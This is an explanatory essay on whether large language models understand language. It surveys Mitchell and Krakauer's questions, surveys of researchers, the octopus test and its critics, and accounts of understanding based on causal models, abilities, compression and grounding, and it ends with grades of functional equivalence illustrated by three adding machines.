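# Can Large Language Models Understand, or Is It "Competence Without Comprehension"?

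## The question Mitchell and Krakauer asked

Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from enormous collections of text, they can converse on almost any subject, and researchers were already arguing before ChatGPT appeared about whether any of this amounts to understanding. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the evolutionary theorist David Krakauer, both at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, reviewed the dispute in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023) and reduced it to three questions:

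1. Is it a category error to speak of understanding in such systems at all? Someone who answers yes holds that the models connect words with other words, whereas understanding connects words with physical, social or mental experience, and that the models will never be the kind of thing that understands.
2. Do the models, or will their near successors, build something like the rich mental models that people think with, even without physical experience? If so, do bigger LLMs build better ones?
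3. If they build nothing of the kind, can their vast systems of statistical correlations still produce abilities "functionally equivalent to human understanding", or even a kind of logic that people cannot reach?

Two further questions follow from the third. Machine-learning researchers call a correlation spurious when it predicts the right answer without being what makes the answer right, and a solution that relies on one a shortcut. Mitchell and Krakauer asked whether those words would still make sense for correlations that served the same function as understanding. They also asked whether we should describe what the models do as "a new, nonhuman form of understanding" rather than "competence without comprehension", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase for doing something well without grasping why it works.

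The questions are less separate than their numbering suggests. Someone can answer yes to both the first and the third, holding that the models are not the kind of thing that can understand but still do everything that understanding does. The remaining disagreement is then largely about the word "understanding". The third question also assumes that a system has either concepts or correlations. But a network might develop something that works as a concept while learning correlations, and then the second and third questions would be about the same mechanism, described in two ways.

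### How developers make a language model

As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over millions or billions of examples, until the network does its task well. Programmers don't write in rules of grammar or facts about the world.

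For a language model the task is to continue a text. The text enters the network as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for every possible next token, given the ones before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" the highest probability. The usual measure of error (the "loss") is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. To produce text, the trained model picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation on the longer sequence.

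Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which represents each token as a list of numbers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to that list, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information about "class" to the numbers for "it".

This first stage, pretraining, uses text and code from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words. It produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner describe as "highly capable but hardly useful". A base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, first on selected pairs of prompts and answers, then on human rankings that favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Many now add training on problems with checkable answers, which teaches the model to work through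 intermediate steps. These later stages make a large difference to users. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) contrasts the public's slight interest in OpenAI's GPT-3 with its great interest in ChatGPT, a fine-tuned descendant of GPT-3, to show how poorly base models converse.

People often conclude from this account that an LLM "only predicts words" and so cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. The first is to overlook the later training, which optimises the model for something other than guessing the next token of an existing text. The second is to treat the goal that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

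After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model's loss will be lower if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". A network that matched the verb to the nearest noun would go wrong here, because "cabinet" is singular, while a network that kept track of the subject would get it right. The training goal is the same for both, so it does not determine which method a network uses. Linguists use sentences like this as tests, and Millière and Buckner report a large body of results in which the predictions of modern models follow the grammatical structure.

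None of this establishes that the models understand anything. The training data and the learning goal constrain what a network can learn, and complexity theorists have proved limits on what transformers can compute under various conditions. Models also memorise some of their training text word for word, though they produce new text as well. But researchers can't settle the question from the training goal alone and have to examine the trained model.

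### A verdict on the models of 2022

After examining the models, Mitchell and Krakauer doubted that they understand. Human understanding, they wrote, rests on concepts that include causal knowledge. These concepts let people generalise, draw analogies, reason about what would have happened otherwise, test hypotheses by acting and explain what they know. Mitchell and Krakauer called these "precisely the abilities lacking in current AI systems", though they added that ever larger LLMs had shown "limited sparks" of them.

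"Current" there means the winter of 2022–23. The journal received the paper in October 2022 and accepted it in February 2023, and the systems it discusses include GPT-3, the first ChatGPT, and Google's PaLM and LaMDA. OpenAI released GPT-4 a week before the paper appeared. The remark is therefore about models several generations old and isn't evidence about today's. Mitchell has since listed gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology among the achievements of large AI systems, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. She still maintains there that a model can appear to understand language without understanding it as humans do.

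### What researchers answered when asked

To show how divided the field was, Mitchell and Krakauer cited a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 2022 and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Among respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed with this statement: "Some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources ..."

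Mitchell and Krakauer present these percentages as shares of 480 respondents, which is slightly off. Although 480 people completed the survey, Michael and colleagues calculated the percentages from the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the preceding three years, leaving out anyone who took no side on the item.

The statement is also weaker than the claim that LLMs understand. It concerns what some possible model could do, and it requires only "non-trivial" understanding. Half the respondents still rejected it, which suggests that many saw an obstacle in text itself that more data would not remove. Agreement rose to 67% when a related item asked about models that also had access to images or other non-textual data, which supports this reading. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, even in principle.

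Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer using the definition they thought the field should use. Two respondents could therefore agree on every fact about the machines and still give opposite answers. The near-even split also partly reflects who was sampled. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the field's main association.

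For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% called current LLM-based systems intelligent. Yet when asked which components of intelligence those systems lacked, only 36% marked language understanding, which Højer and colleagues interpret as a change since the even split of 2022.

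It may be one, but the comparison is weak. The earlier item was about a possible text-only model, and the later one was about existing products. An unmarked box also doesn't mean that the respondent thinks the models have the ability. In the same list, 47% did not mark embodiment as lacking, even though ChatGPT has no body.

*NLP Meets the World* (2025) observes that researchers still disagree on whether a language model must understand in order to predict. This is partly because they don't agree on what cognitive terms like "understand" mean.

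### Who holds which view

The linguist Emily Bender most firmly denies that LLMs understand language. She and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text learns the form of language and not its meaning, which comes close to saying that attributing understanding to it is a category error. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, now denies that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to a coherent set of technologies. In 2022, Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun took the milder position that LLMs have a "shallow understanding" but will never get beyond it through language alone. Skeptics usually give the example of "tickle", a word an LLM can use for a sensation it has never had.

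Mitchell's doubts are more empirical, since she leaves open what future evidence might show. Krakauer answered "yes and no" when a journalist asked him the question for the Nautilus article *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* (2023). He thought that the models have the kind of understanding involved in coordination, as when one person asks for the spoon and another passes it, but that they probably lack the constructive kind, which lets a student who has learned some calculus apply it to a problem the teacher never mentioned. Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, has studied the matter through experiments, including Turing tests, in which people converse with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a human or a machine.

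*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) in effect answers yes to the second question. It argues that languages contain abstractions that cultures have worked out over generations, so a powerful enough learner exposed to language "learns a compressed model of the world", including many of the causal structures behind human thought. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google wrote in 2021 that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". Writing for Long Now about his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, he rejects the claim that a model can only be a simulacrum of an intelligent entity. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has also said publicly that the models understand.

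One argument on this side appeals to users' judgement. *Large language models have learned to use language* asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are "credulous dolts" who cannot tell competent language use from parroting. Sceptics can reply by citing the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot that convinced people it understood them. Large numbers of satisfied users show that the models are useful, but they are poor evidence that the models understand, because people would form the same impression of a sufficiently fluent system that understood nothing.

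### The argument as a chain

Much of the disagreement comes from people objecting to different steps of the same argument. That argument, which is behind the third question and its two follow-ups, has five steps.

1. The requirement. There must be something that understanding requires. If bodily experience is part of it, the argument stops here for any model trained on text alone, whatever the model can do.
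2. Equivalence. If the requirement is a set of abilities, a system of correlations could meet it by doing the same work as human understanding. The strength of this claim depends on how wide a range of work it covers, and on whether the system must also do the work in a similar way.
3. Spuriousness. A correlation that keeps giving right answers across that range, even when conditions change, is hard to call spurious. One that fails as soon as the test items look unfamiliar deserves the name.
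4. Evidence. Whether any actual model gets this far is a question of fact, and a high test score does not answer it. As Millière and Buckner point out, a model can be right for the wrong reasons, and it can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. They recommend controlled experiments with new material, together with study of the internal mechanisms that cause the behaviour.
5. Description. If the evidence holds up, there is still a choice between calling the result competence without comprehension and calling it a nonhuman form of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer leaned cautiously towards the second, with DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero and its protein-structure program AlphaFold as their examples. A critic could accept every earlier step and still object that a system which does the work of understanding need not have any.

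## What understanding is said to require

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have given at least four serious accounts of what understanding requires, and these accounts partly concern different things. Philosophers of science usually ask what it is to understand why something happens, such as why water boils, while linguists ask what it is to understand a sentence. The dispute over LLMs mixes the two questions, because a chatbot deals with boiling water only through sentences about it.

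An everyday example helps compare the four accounts. Someone fills a kettle, puts it on a lit gas stove and goes out. The water boils away, and the dry metal then gets much hotter than boiling water, until the kettle buckles or something nearby catches fire. Most adults think of all this when they read "She was on the train when she remembered the kettle." The accounts disagree about what these readers' understanding consists of.

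### Causal models

For Mitchell and Krakauer, understanding depends on concepts, meaning mental models of "external categories, situations, and events" and of one's own inner states. Someone without the concept of a kettle couldn't understand a sentence about a kettle, however well she knew which words tend to appear near "kettle". They suggest that this kind of understanding needs little data, uses sparse models, makes clear what depends on what, and comes with a strong intuition for mechanisms.

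Their example is the history of astronomy. Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets by placing each one on a small circle that itself moved around a larger circle. Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, and Newton derived the ellipses from gravity. The models became more compact, and Newton's also let astronomers work out where Mars would be if the Sun were twice as heavy. Ptolemy's circles could be used to predict where Mars would be next March, but not to answer that question, because his model doesn't include the Sun's mass.

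The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of explanation on this difference in 2003. An explanation, he holds, answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. More exactly, it tells us how the outcome would change under an intervention, in which someone changes one factor directly and lets the consequences follow. Suppose the kettle has a whistle. Silence is then good evidence that the water isn't boiling, but pulling off the whistle won't cool the water. Researchers on causation write the difference like this:

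P(boiling | silent) is low

P(boiling | do(silent)) = P(boiling)

A record of when untouched kettles whistled and when they boiled would give P(boiling | silent), the probability that a kettle is boiling when it is silent. The record would not, by itself, give P(boiling | do(silent)), where "do" means that someone silenced the kettle by removing its whistle. A person with a causal model of the kettle knows both probabilities.

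A system that learns from correlations in text could still learn a causal model, because people write down what they did and what happened next. They also give warnings, such as "if you take the whistle off, keep an eye on it". A network that predicts such sentences well may represent how a kettle's flame, water and whistle depend on one another, or it may only have learned which phrases go together. If understanding requires a causal model, researchers have to find out which, for instance by asking the network about changes that no text describes.

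The requirement to learn from little data concerns how someone came to understand rather than whether they understand. It would rule out understanding in any model trained on trillions of words, whatever the training produced. But a pupil who needs two hundred worked examples to grasp fractions still grasps them. The astronomy example doesn't support the requirement either, since Kepler worked from decades of observations by Tycho Brahe. Learning from few examples is more plausible as a description of how people usually learn than as a condition for understanding.

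Cognitive scientists also disagree about what concepts are. Mitchell and Krakauer mention theories that concepts rest on bodily metaphors or on simulations of particular situations. If one of these theories is right, a system may need something like a body to have even a causal model of a kettle.

### Abilities

Alison Hills, a moral philosopher, described understanding in 2016 as something a person can do. To understand why something is so, she argued, is to have the link between the fact and its reason under your control. Someone who understands why the kettle was ruined can:

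- follow another person's explanation of it;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude that the kettle will be ruined when she hears that it is still on a lit stove;
- give the right reason when she hears that it is ruined;
- draw the conclusion in a similar case, such as a pan of soup on a low flame;
- give the right reason in a similar case, such as an engine that seized after its coolant leaked.

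Nearly all philosophers agree that a person can know a correct explanation without understanding it. A child might recite that the water boils away and the metal overheats without knowing what will happen to the soup. Hills's list includes similar cases to detect this. Some of her opponents reply that anyone who properly knows an explanation already has these abilities, so understanding is nothing extra. This disagreement hardly matters for a language model, because researchers would ask it the same questions either way.

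It matters more whether the abilities constitute understanding or are only signs of it. Mitchell and Krakauer have a similar list, which includes generalising and explaining, but they think concepts produce these abilities in people, so they can ask whether a system might have the abilities without the concepts. That question doesn't arise on Hills's account, because a system that really had every ability on her list would understand why the kettle was ruined. One right answer wouldn't show that it had these abilities, since an ability has to be reliable across cases.

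Hills's list also can't be used to rebut a critic who denies that LLMs understand language. To "follow another person's explanation" already sounds like a kind of understanding, and the critic will say that a model merely produces a suitable response to the explanation.

### Formal and functional language ability

The ability to explain something in one's own words is also hard to judge in such a fluent system. For this reason, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) divide language ability, which they call "competence", into two kinds in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*.

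Formal ability is the ability to use a language correctly. An English speaker knows that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" couldn't, that the verb in "the dogs in my bedroom *are* asleep" agrees with "dogs", and that "a days" is wrong although "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional ability is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, world knowledge, social sense and keeping track of a situation as it develops. Writing a grammatical sentence about the woman on the train takes formal ability, while suggesting that she ring the neighbour who has a key takes functional ability.

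The division comes from studies of the brain. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, work through logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that people wrongly infer from an LLM's fluency that it can think, or from its bad reasoning that we can learn nothing about language from it.

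In the 2024 version of their paper, Mahowald and colleagues judged models' formal ability in English to be close to the human level. One small model, trained on about as much text as a child might hear, scored 86% on a test of grammatical contrasts, while people scored 89%. They called functional ability patchy and noted that it often depended on extra training. For example, a model might use "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly but fail to infer that the semantics improves when the syntax does. Their judgement of functional ability is now partly out of date, because functional ability includes mathematical reasoning and the gold medals Mitchell lists came later.

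The division is still useful, but the brain evidence shows only that the two abilities are separate in people, and they may not be separate in a network. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether they are, and considers whether models would do better at functional tasks if the mechanisms were as distinct as they are in the brain.

### Compression

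Daniel Wilkenfeld, another philosopher, identifies understanding with compression. On his account, you understand something when you hold a compact representation of it from which you can generate the information you need, so understanding comes in degrees.

Suppose someone wants to know how long a kettle takes to boil. She could make a table covering 20 amounts of water (0.1 to 2 litres), 50 starting temperatures (1 to 50 °C) and 20 burner settings (100 to 2,000 watts). That comes to 20 × 50 × 20 = 20,000 entries, or about 80,000 digits if she allows four for each. Or she could use a rule:

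t = 4,200 × V × (100 − T) / P

Here V is the volume in litres, T the starting temperature, P the power that reaches the water in watts, and t the time in seconds. One litre at 20 °C and 2,000 watts takes 4,200 × 1 × 80 / 2,000 = 168 seconds. The rule is about twenty characters long, and she can recover the whole table from it. She can also use it for three litres, which the table doesn't cover. Even if she adds instructions for doing multiplication and division, the rule is still far shorter than the table.

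Real kettles lose heat, so the rule will be slightly off. She can then keep the rule together with a list of small corrections, and compare descriptions by their total length:

total length = length of the rule + length of the corrections

Statisticians use the term "minimum description length" for choosing the description with the smallest total length. If the boiling times were random, no rule would shorten the table, so there would be nothing to understand.

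A short description may leave out causes. "It whistles when it boils" compresses a long record of kettles very well, but someone who knew only that couldn't tell what removing the whistle would do. Understanding also requires the ability to use the description. A zip file of a physics textbook is compact, but nobody thinks it understands physics.

Language models are compressors in an exact sense. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a suitable code can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1,024. This code length is the training loss with a different base for the logarithm, so a model with a lower loss can store the same text in less space. A fair total must also include the size of the model, and GPT-3 alone has 175 billion weights. Whether the total is small depends on how much text the model has to encode.

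Such a model, though, compresses text about kettles. Lupyan and colleagues' argument for a compressed model of the world assumes that the shortest way to capture the text is to model the things it describes. Mitchell and Krakauer report the contrary view that LLMs are compressed stores of human knowledge, closer to encyclopedias than to agents. Both sides accept that LLMs compress. To decide between them, researchers would have to find out whether a model uses something like the rule across thousands of different sentences about heating, or has a separate shortcut for each kind of sentence.

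### Contact with the world

None of the requirements so far involves a body or senses, except on some theories of concepts. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a dictionary that explained Chinese words in Chinese. She would look up one string of unfamiliar shapes and find only more of them. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and raised it against the rule-based programs of his day. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models face it too. These models compute with lists of numbers (vectors) instead of symbols, but training on text alone still seems to relate the vectors only to one another.

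The best-known argument of this kind is the octopus test. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, begin with definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

To understand an expression is to recover the communicative intent that the speaker is using it to convey. The expression's standing meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next, helps the listener do this. For example, "Is the kettle still on?" is always a question about whether the kettle is on, but when the speaker wants the listener to go and turn it off, she has to work that out from the situation.

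The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning connects forms with something that isn't language.
2. A language model, as Bender and Koller use the term, is a system trained only to predict strings. Its training data contain forms and nothing else.
3. One half of every pair in M is therefore missing from the data. More text adds more of the half that was already there.
4. So the system has nothing from which to learn the relation.

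In the story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns from statistical patterns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. As long as A wants small talk, the octopus may go undetected. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it. The octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do with similar messages. A may find the reply sensible, but only because A reads meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say that A would detect the octopus at this point, because a useful answer requires connecting the words with real things.

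The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction that a system trained only on form will eventually respond in a way that reveals its lack of understanding. GPT-2 did so immediately in 2019, when Bender and Koller entered a plea for help against a bear and the model returned, "You're not going to get away with this!" But Coelho Mollo and Millière note that by 2023 LLMs often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. In their version of the story, the islanders may never notice anything wrong.

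The remaining claim, about meaning, depends mostly on how meaning is defined. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) observes that, given Bender and Koller's definition, a system that deals with forms alone fails to understand "by definition". Anyone who rejects the definition needs a further reason to accept the conclusion. Still, the octopus does lack something, because if someone put a coconut and a coil of rope in front of it, it couldn't tell which word referred to which object.

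Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asking it to run a program. They admit that this is unfair and say that is the point, since code alone doesn't show what happens when it runs. Colleagues objected that GitHub also contains unit tests, which record what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get some meaning from these if its developer had equipped it to recognise them, and called this partial grounding. Because unit tests are also text, this concession implies that some text can supply more than form.

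The argument is also narrower than people often assume. Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from labelled relations between sentences, and they allow that photographs or records of interaction could teach a system some meaning. In its strict form, the argument therefore applies to base models trained on text alone. The chatbots people use have had further training on human judgements, and many also take images.

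Bender and Koller add evidence from children. Dutch children who watch German television don't pick up German from it, and English-learning infants learn to distinguish Mandarin sounds by listening to a live speaker but not to a recording. This is good evidence about how children learn, but weak evidence about a network trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

*Large Language Models* (2023) treats Bender and Koller's division between form and meaning as similar to Mahowald and colleagues' division between formal and functional ability. The two differ over word meaning, which Mahowald and colleagues count as part of formal ability and which Bender and Koller think a text-only system can't learn. Mahowald and colleagues also accept that people learn a great deal of non-linguistic knowledge through language, so a model could learn it the same way.

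### Meaning without reference

Other critics of the octopus test attack its first step. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts, a position philosophers call conceptual role theory. There is no object one could point to for "justice", and a perpetual motion machine can't exist. They extend the argument to words for ordinary objects, such as "postage stamp". Stamps could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online, and people would still recognise them as stamps if one paid for them to have a letter delivered. Nobody has considered all these possible stamps in advance, so the set of actual and possible stamps can't have fixed the concept. On their view, "kettle" would likewise get its meaning from its ties to "water", "stove", "boil" and "tea".

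Piantadosi and Hill think that text contains clues to such roles because people who had the concepts wrote it. Similarly, physicists can develop a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces those movements. Mathematicians have shown that the shape of a many-dimensional system can sometimes be reconstructed from a one-dimensional record of its behaviour, and text might be a similarly reduced record of human thought. As evidence, they cite a text-only model whose representations of colour words reproduced much of the layout of colour space.

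Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they agree that the octopus also lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. They compare it to a person who doesn't know that water is H₂O but still has a concept of water, even though part of it is missing.

Millière and Buckner list several difficulties. If meaning depends on the whole network of concepts, a change anywhere in it could change every meaning. Ned Block, who developed the theory, was unsure whether a concept's role is its content or only helps to determine it. He also required the roles to extend from perception to behaviour, and LLMs have neither in any straightforward way. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes a similar objection to theories that locate meaning in inference, arguing that at some stage somebody has to be able to look at a cat and say "this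 is a cat".

In earlier work, Millière and Buckner distinguished inferential competence, the ability to define, paraphrase, translate and draw conclusions, from referential competence, the ability to recognise a kettle, call it one, and fetch it when asked. Piantadosi and Hill make a good case that text can teach inferential competence. Their argument doesn't extend to referential competence, so the octopus would still be unable to recognise a coconut in front of it.

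### Borrowed reference

But people talk successfully about things they have never encountered. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the mathematician Peano and the Andromeda galaxy as examples. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that names like these refer because of a chain of use that leads back, through other speakers, to the thing itself. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this argument to LLMs. If a model counts as a member of the community whose texts it learned from, then its word "Peano" may also refer to Peano.

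Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from, and it isn't clear that a language model intends anything. Millière and Buckner describe several ways around this problem. Koch argues that a system designed to continue existing patterns of use doesn't need the intention, because its design serves the same purpose. Pepp drops the condition altogether, arguing that a name can pass from speaker to speaker by mechanical repetition.

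Either answer may show that a model's words refer to things, but understanding requires much more than reference. The word "kettle" in a printed cookbook refers to kettles, even though the cookbook doesn't understand anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask for more than a chain of use. They want to know when a system's inner states, and not only its outputs, are about things in the world without anyone having to interpret them. For this, the states must carry information about those things, though the information can be second-hand. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it. The system must also have acquired a function that depends on how the world is, so that its states can be wrong about the world. Predicting the next token doesn't obviously supply such a function, because a model can correctly predict a false sentence.

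Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human rankings can give a model the function of getting facts right, because raters mark down untrue answers. A model with this function fails at it when it claims that a full kettle boils dry in two seconds. One worry is that raters reward what they believe, or what sounds convincing, whether or not it is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a system can have a function it often fails to fulfil. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the training selected for truth instead of plausibility, which will depend on how carefully the raters check.

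On this view, pictures don't automatically help. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions, but both are records made by people, and nothing in its training depends on whether the records are accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that CLIP's states don't refer to things in the world, although a text-only chatbot's may. They accept that an agent in a virtual room did achieve reference, because its success depended on the object whose name it had learned. The agent looked at an unfamiliar object, received the text "This is a dax", and later earned a reward for picking up a dax when told to.

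*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) answers the octopus test differently. It reports that models trained separately on text and on images arrive at a similar arrangement of concepts, and that the pattern extends to sound and to recordings of brain activity. It takes this as evidence that text contains implicit grounding. The finding is relevant to whether text can teach the structure of the world, but matching structure alone is not reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that almost any two collections can be mapped onto each other in some way, so a match needs the right causal history to count as reference. They also say that grounded states are probably not enough for understanding.

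### Whether talk of understanding is a category error

A category error is a mistake about what kind of thing something is, such as asking how much Wednesday weighs. If "LLMs understand" were a category error, experiments on LLMs couldn't settle the question, just as better scales couldn't weigh Wednesday. A critic who calls it a category error needs a reason that applies to every possible model. Most argue that understanding requires contact with the world, which they say LLMs lack.

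Mitchell and Krakauer's "tickle" example requires closer contact than the octopus test does. A camera would show the octopus what a coconut looks like, but it wouldn't let a computer feel a tickle. The example is persuasive because a tickle is hardly anything apart from how it feels. There is more to a kettle than how it looks or sounds. A woman born deaf can learn from books that a kettle whistles when it boils, and can explain why people want one that does. So even if no LLM fully understands "tickle", it doesn't follow that none understands "kettle".

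Mitchell and Krakauer report another reason, which is that "intelligence" and "agency" may be the wrong categories for something so like a library. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have worked out a version of this view, in which a model's output inherits its meaning from the people who wrote the training text. They also found a problem with it, which Millière and Buckner describe. A model can make a picture out of typed characters and invent names for the picture's parts, and it can't have inherited what those names refer to. Lederman and Mahowald respond that we may credit a model with intentions if this is the most workable way to explain its behaviour, though a model with intentions is no longer much like a library.

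*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that the dispute treats "understanding" as a single thing. Attributing understanding to a language model might be a category error when it involves feeling a tickle but not when it involves working out why a kettle was ruined.

### What each account settles in advance

Imagine a cook who has used kettles for forty years but can't explain what happens in them, and two language models trained only on text. One answers every question about kettles using a compact internal model of heat and water. The other gives the same answers by combining an enormous number of separate regularities.

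| | Causal model | Abilities | Compression | Own contact with the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Yes | In part: she can predict but not explain | Yes, for everyday cases | Yes |
| Model with a compact inner model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model with many separate regularities | No | Yes, as far as its answers hold up in new cases | No | No |

Only the last column can be applied without examining the models, and which systems it excludes depends on what counts as contact. If understanding a word requires having felt what it describes, this excludes any system without feelings, even one with cameras and robot arms. Bender and Koller's definition excludes systems trained on strings alone and leaves open whether other systems understand. If borrowed reference is enough contact, even a text-only model might qualify, but researchers would still have to show that it understood anything.

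The other accounts treat the question as one that evidence can settle, but they don't all require the same kind of evidence. Researchers can test for Hills's abilities by giving a model new cases. These tests can't show whether it has a causal model or a compact one, because the two models at the stove give identical answers. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings.

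## What it would mean to be functionally equivalent

Whether the two models at the stove are functionally equivalent depends on the definition. Mitchell and Krakauer used the phrase without formally defining it, and it can mean at least three things.

### Three grades of equivalence

Take any question x. Let h(x) be the answer that a competent person would give with enough time and care, and m(x) the machine's answer. For open-ended questions, "m(x) = h(x)" means that the machine's answer is as good as the person's, even if the wording differs. D is a distribution of questions, meaning a range of questions with their frequencies. The three grades, from weakest to strongest, are:

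1. Matching answers. The machine agrees with people on nearly all the questions in one distribution:

   P[m(x) = h(x)] ≥ 1 − ε, for x drawn from D

2. Robust matching. The machine still agrees with people when the cases or their frequencies change. F is a family of distributions that contains D and many altered versions of it:

   P[m(x) = h(x)] ≥ 1 − ε, for x drawn from D′, for every D′ in F

3. Same algorithm. The machine matches people robustly and also reaches its answers by the same steps, using the same kinds of representation.

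The number ε is the error rate we tolerate. Suppose it is 0.01, and one kettle question in two hundred concerns induction hobs. A machine could get every induction question wrong and still count as matching people's answers about kettles. It would fail at robust matching if F included a distribution of only induction questions.

F should therefore contain the changes that someone who understands the subject can handle, such as replacing the kettle with a pan of soup. Robust matching would be a modest achievement if F contained only rewordings of the original questions, and if it contained every possible question, no machine would qualify and most people wouldn't either.

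The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Matching answers and robust matching are both weak equivalence, the first over a narrower range of inputs than the second. Pylyshyn looked for evidence of strong equivalence in measures such as response times. If people take longer over one problem than another, a program that uses the same algorithm should also need more steps for it.

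In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr separated three levels of explanation: what a system computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and which physical parts carry the algorithm out. In one of his examples, we can say that a cash register adds prices, and why addition is the right operation for a shop, without knowing whether it uses decimal or binary digits. The same-algorithm grade concerns Marr's middle level. None of the grades concerns the physical parts, so running on chips instead of neurons doesn't count against a language model.

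### Three ways to add two numbers

Addition shows how the grades come apart. Imagine three machines that add whole numbers from 0 to 99.

The table machine stores 100 × 100 = 10,000 answers, one for each pair of numbers. Given 47 + 36, it finds the entry for that pair, which is 83.

The carrying machine stores only the sums of single digits and works from right to left, as children learn at school. It adds 7 and 6 to get 13, writes down the 3 and carries the 1. Then it adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, so the answer is 83.

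The estimating machine has two parts. One part produces a rough estimate e of the sum, which may be wrong by up to 2%. The other part works out the exact last digit, using only the last digits of the two numbers. The machine then chooses the number nearest to e that ends in that digit. For 47 + 36 the estimate might be 84.5, and the last digit must be 3, so the machine chooses 83 over 73 and 93. This method always works if the estimate is off by less than 5:

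|e − (a + b)| < 5

The largest possible sum is 99 + 99 = 198, and 2% of 198 is just under 4, so the estimating machine never makes a mistake in this range.

All three machines give the same answers to all 10,000 questions. Someone who saw only those answers couldn't tell the machines apart, no matter how many sums she gave them.

Now suppose she asks for 478 + 367, which is 845. The table machine has no entry for this pair. It would need a million entries to cover numbers up to 999, and each further digit would multiply that by 100. The carrying machine gets 845 without any alteration. The estimating machine's estimate may be off by as much as 17. If it estimates 858, its answer will be 855, the nearest number ending in 5. Mistakes like this become possible once the sum reaches 250, and they are always off by a multiple of ten. An observer who collected enough of them could guess how the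 machine works, so behaviour can sometimes reveal an algorithm if someone tests the right cases.

The machines also differ in how they could explain their answers. An accurate account of the carrying machine's steps would teach a listener to add other numbers. An accurate account of the table machine would only mention an entry in a table. But an engineer could give any of the machines a stored textbook explanation of carrying, which would correctly describe a way to add even though only the carrying machine works that way. Researchers have found addition circuits that resemble the estimating machine in real language models.

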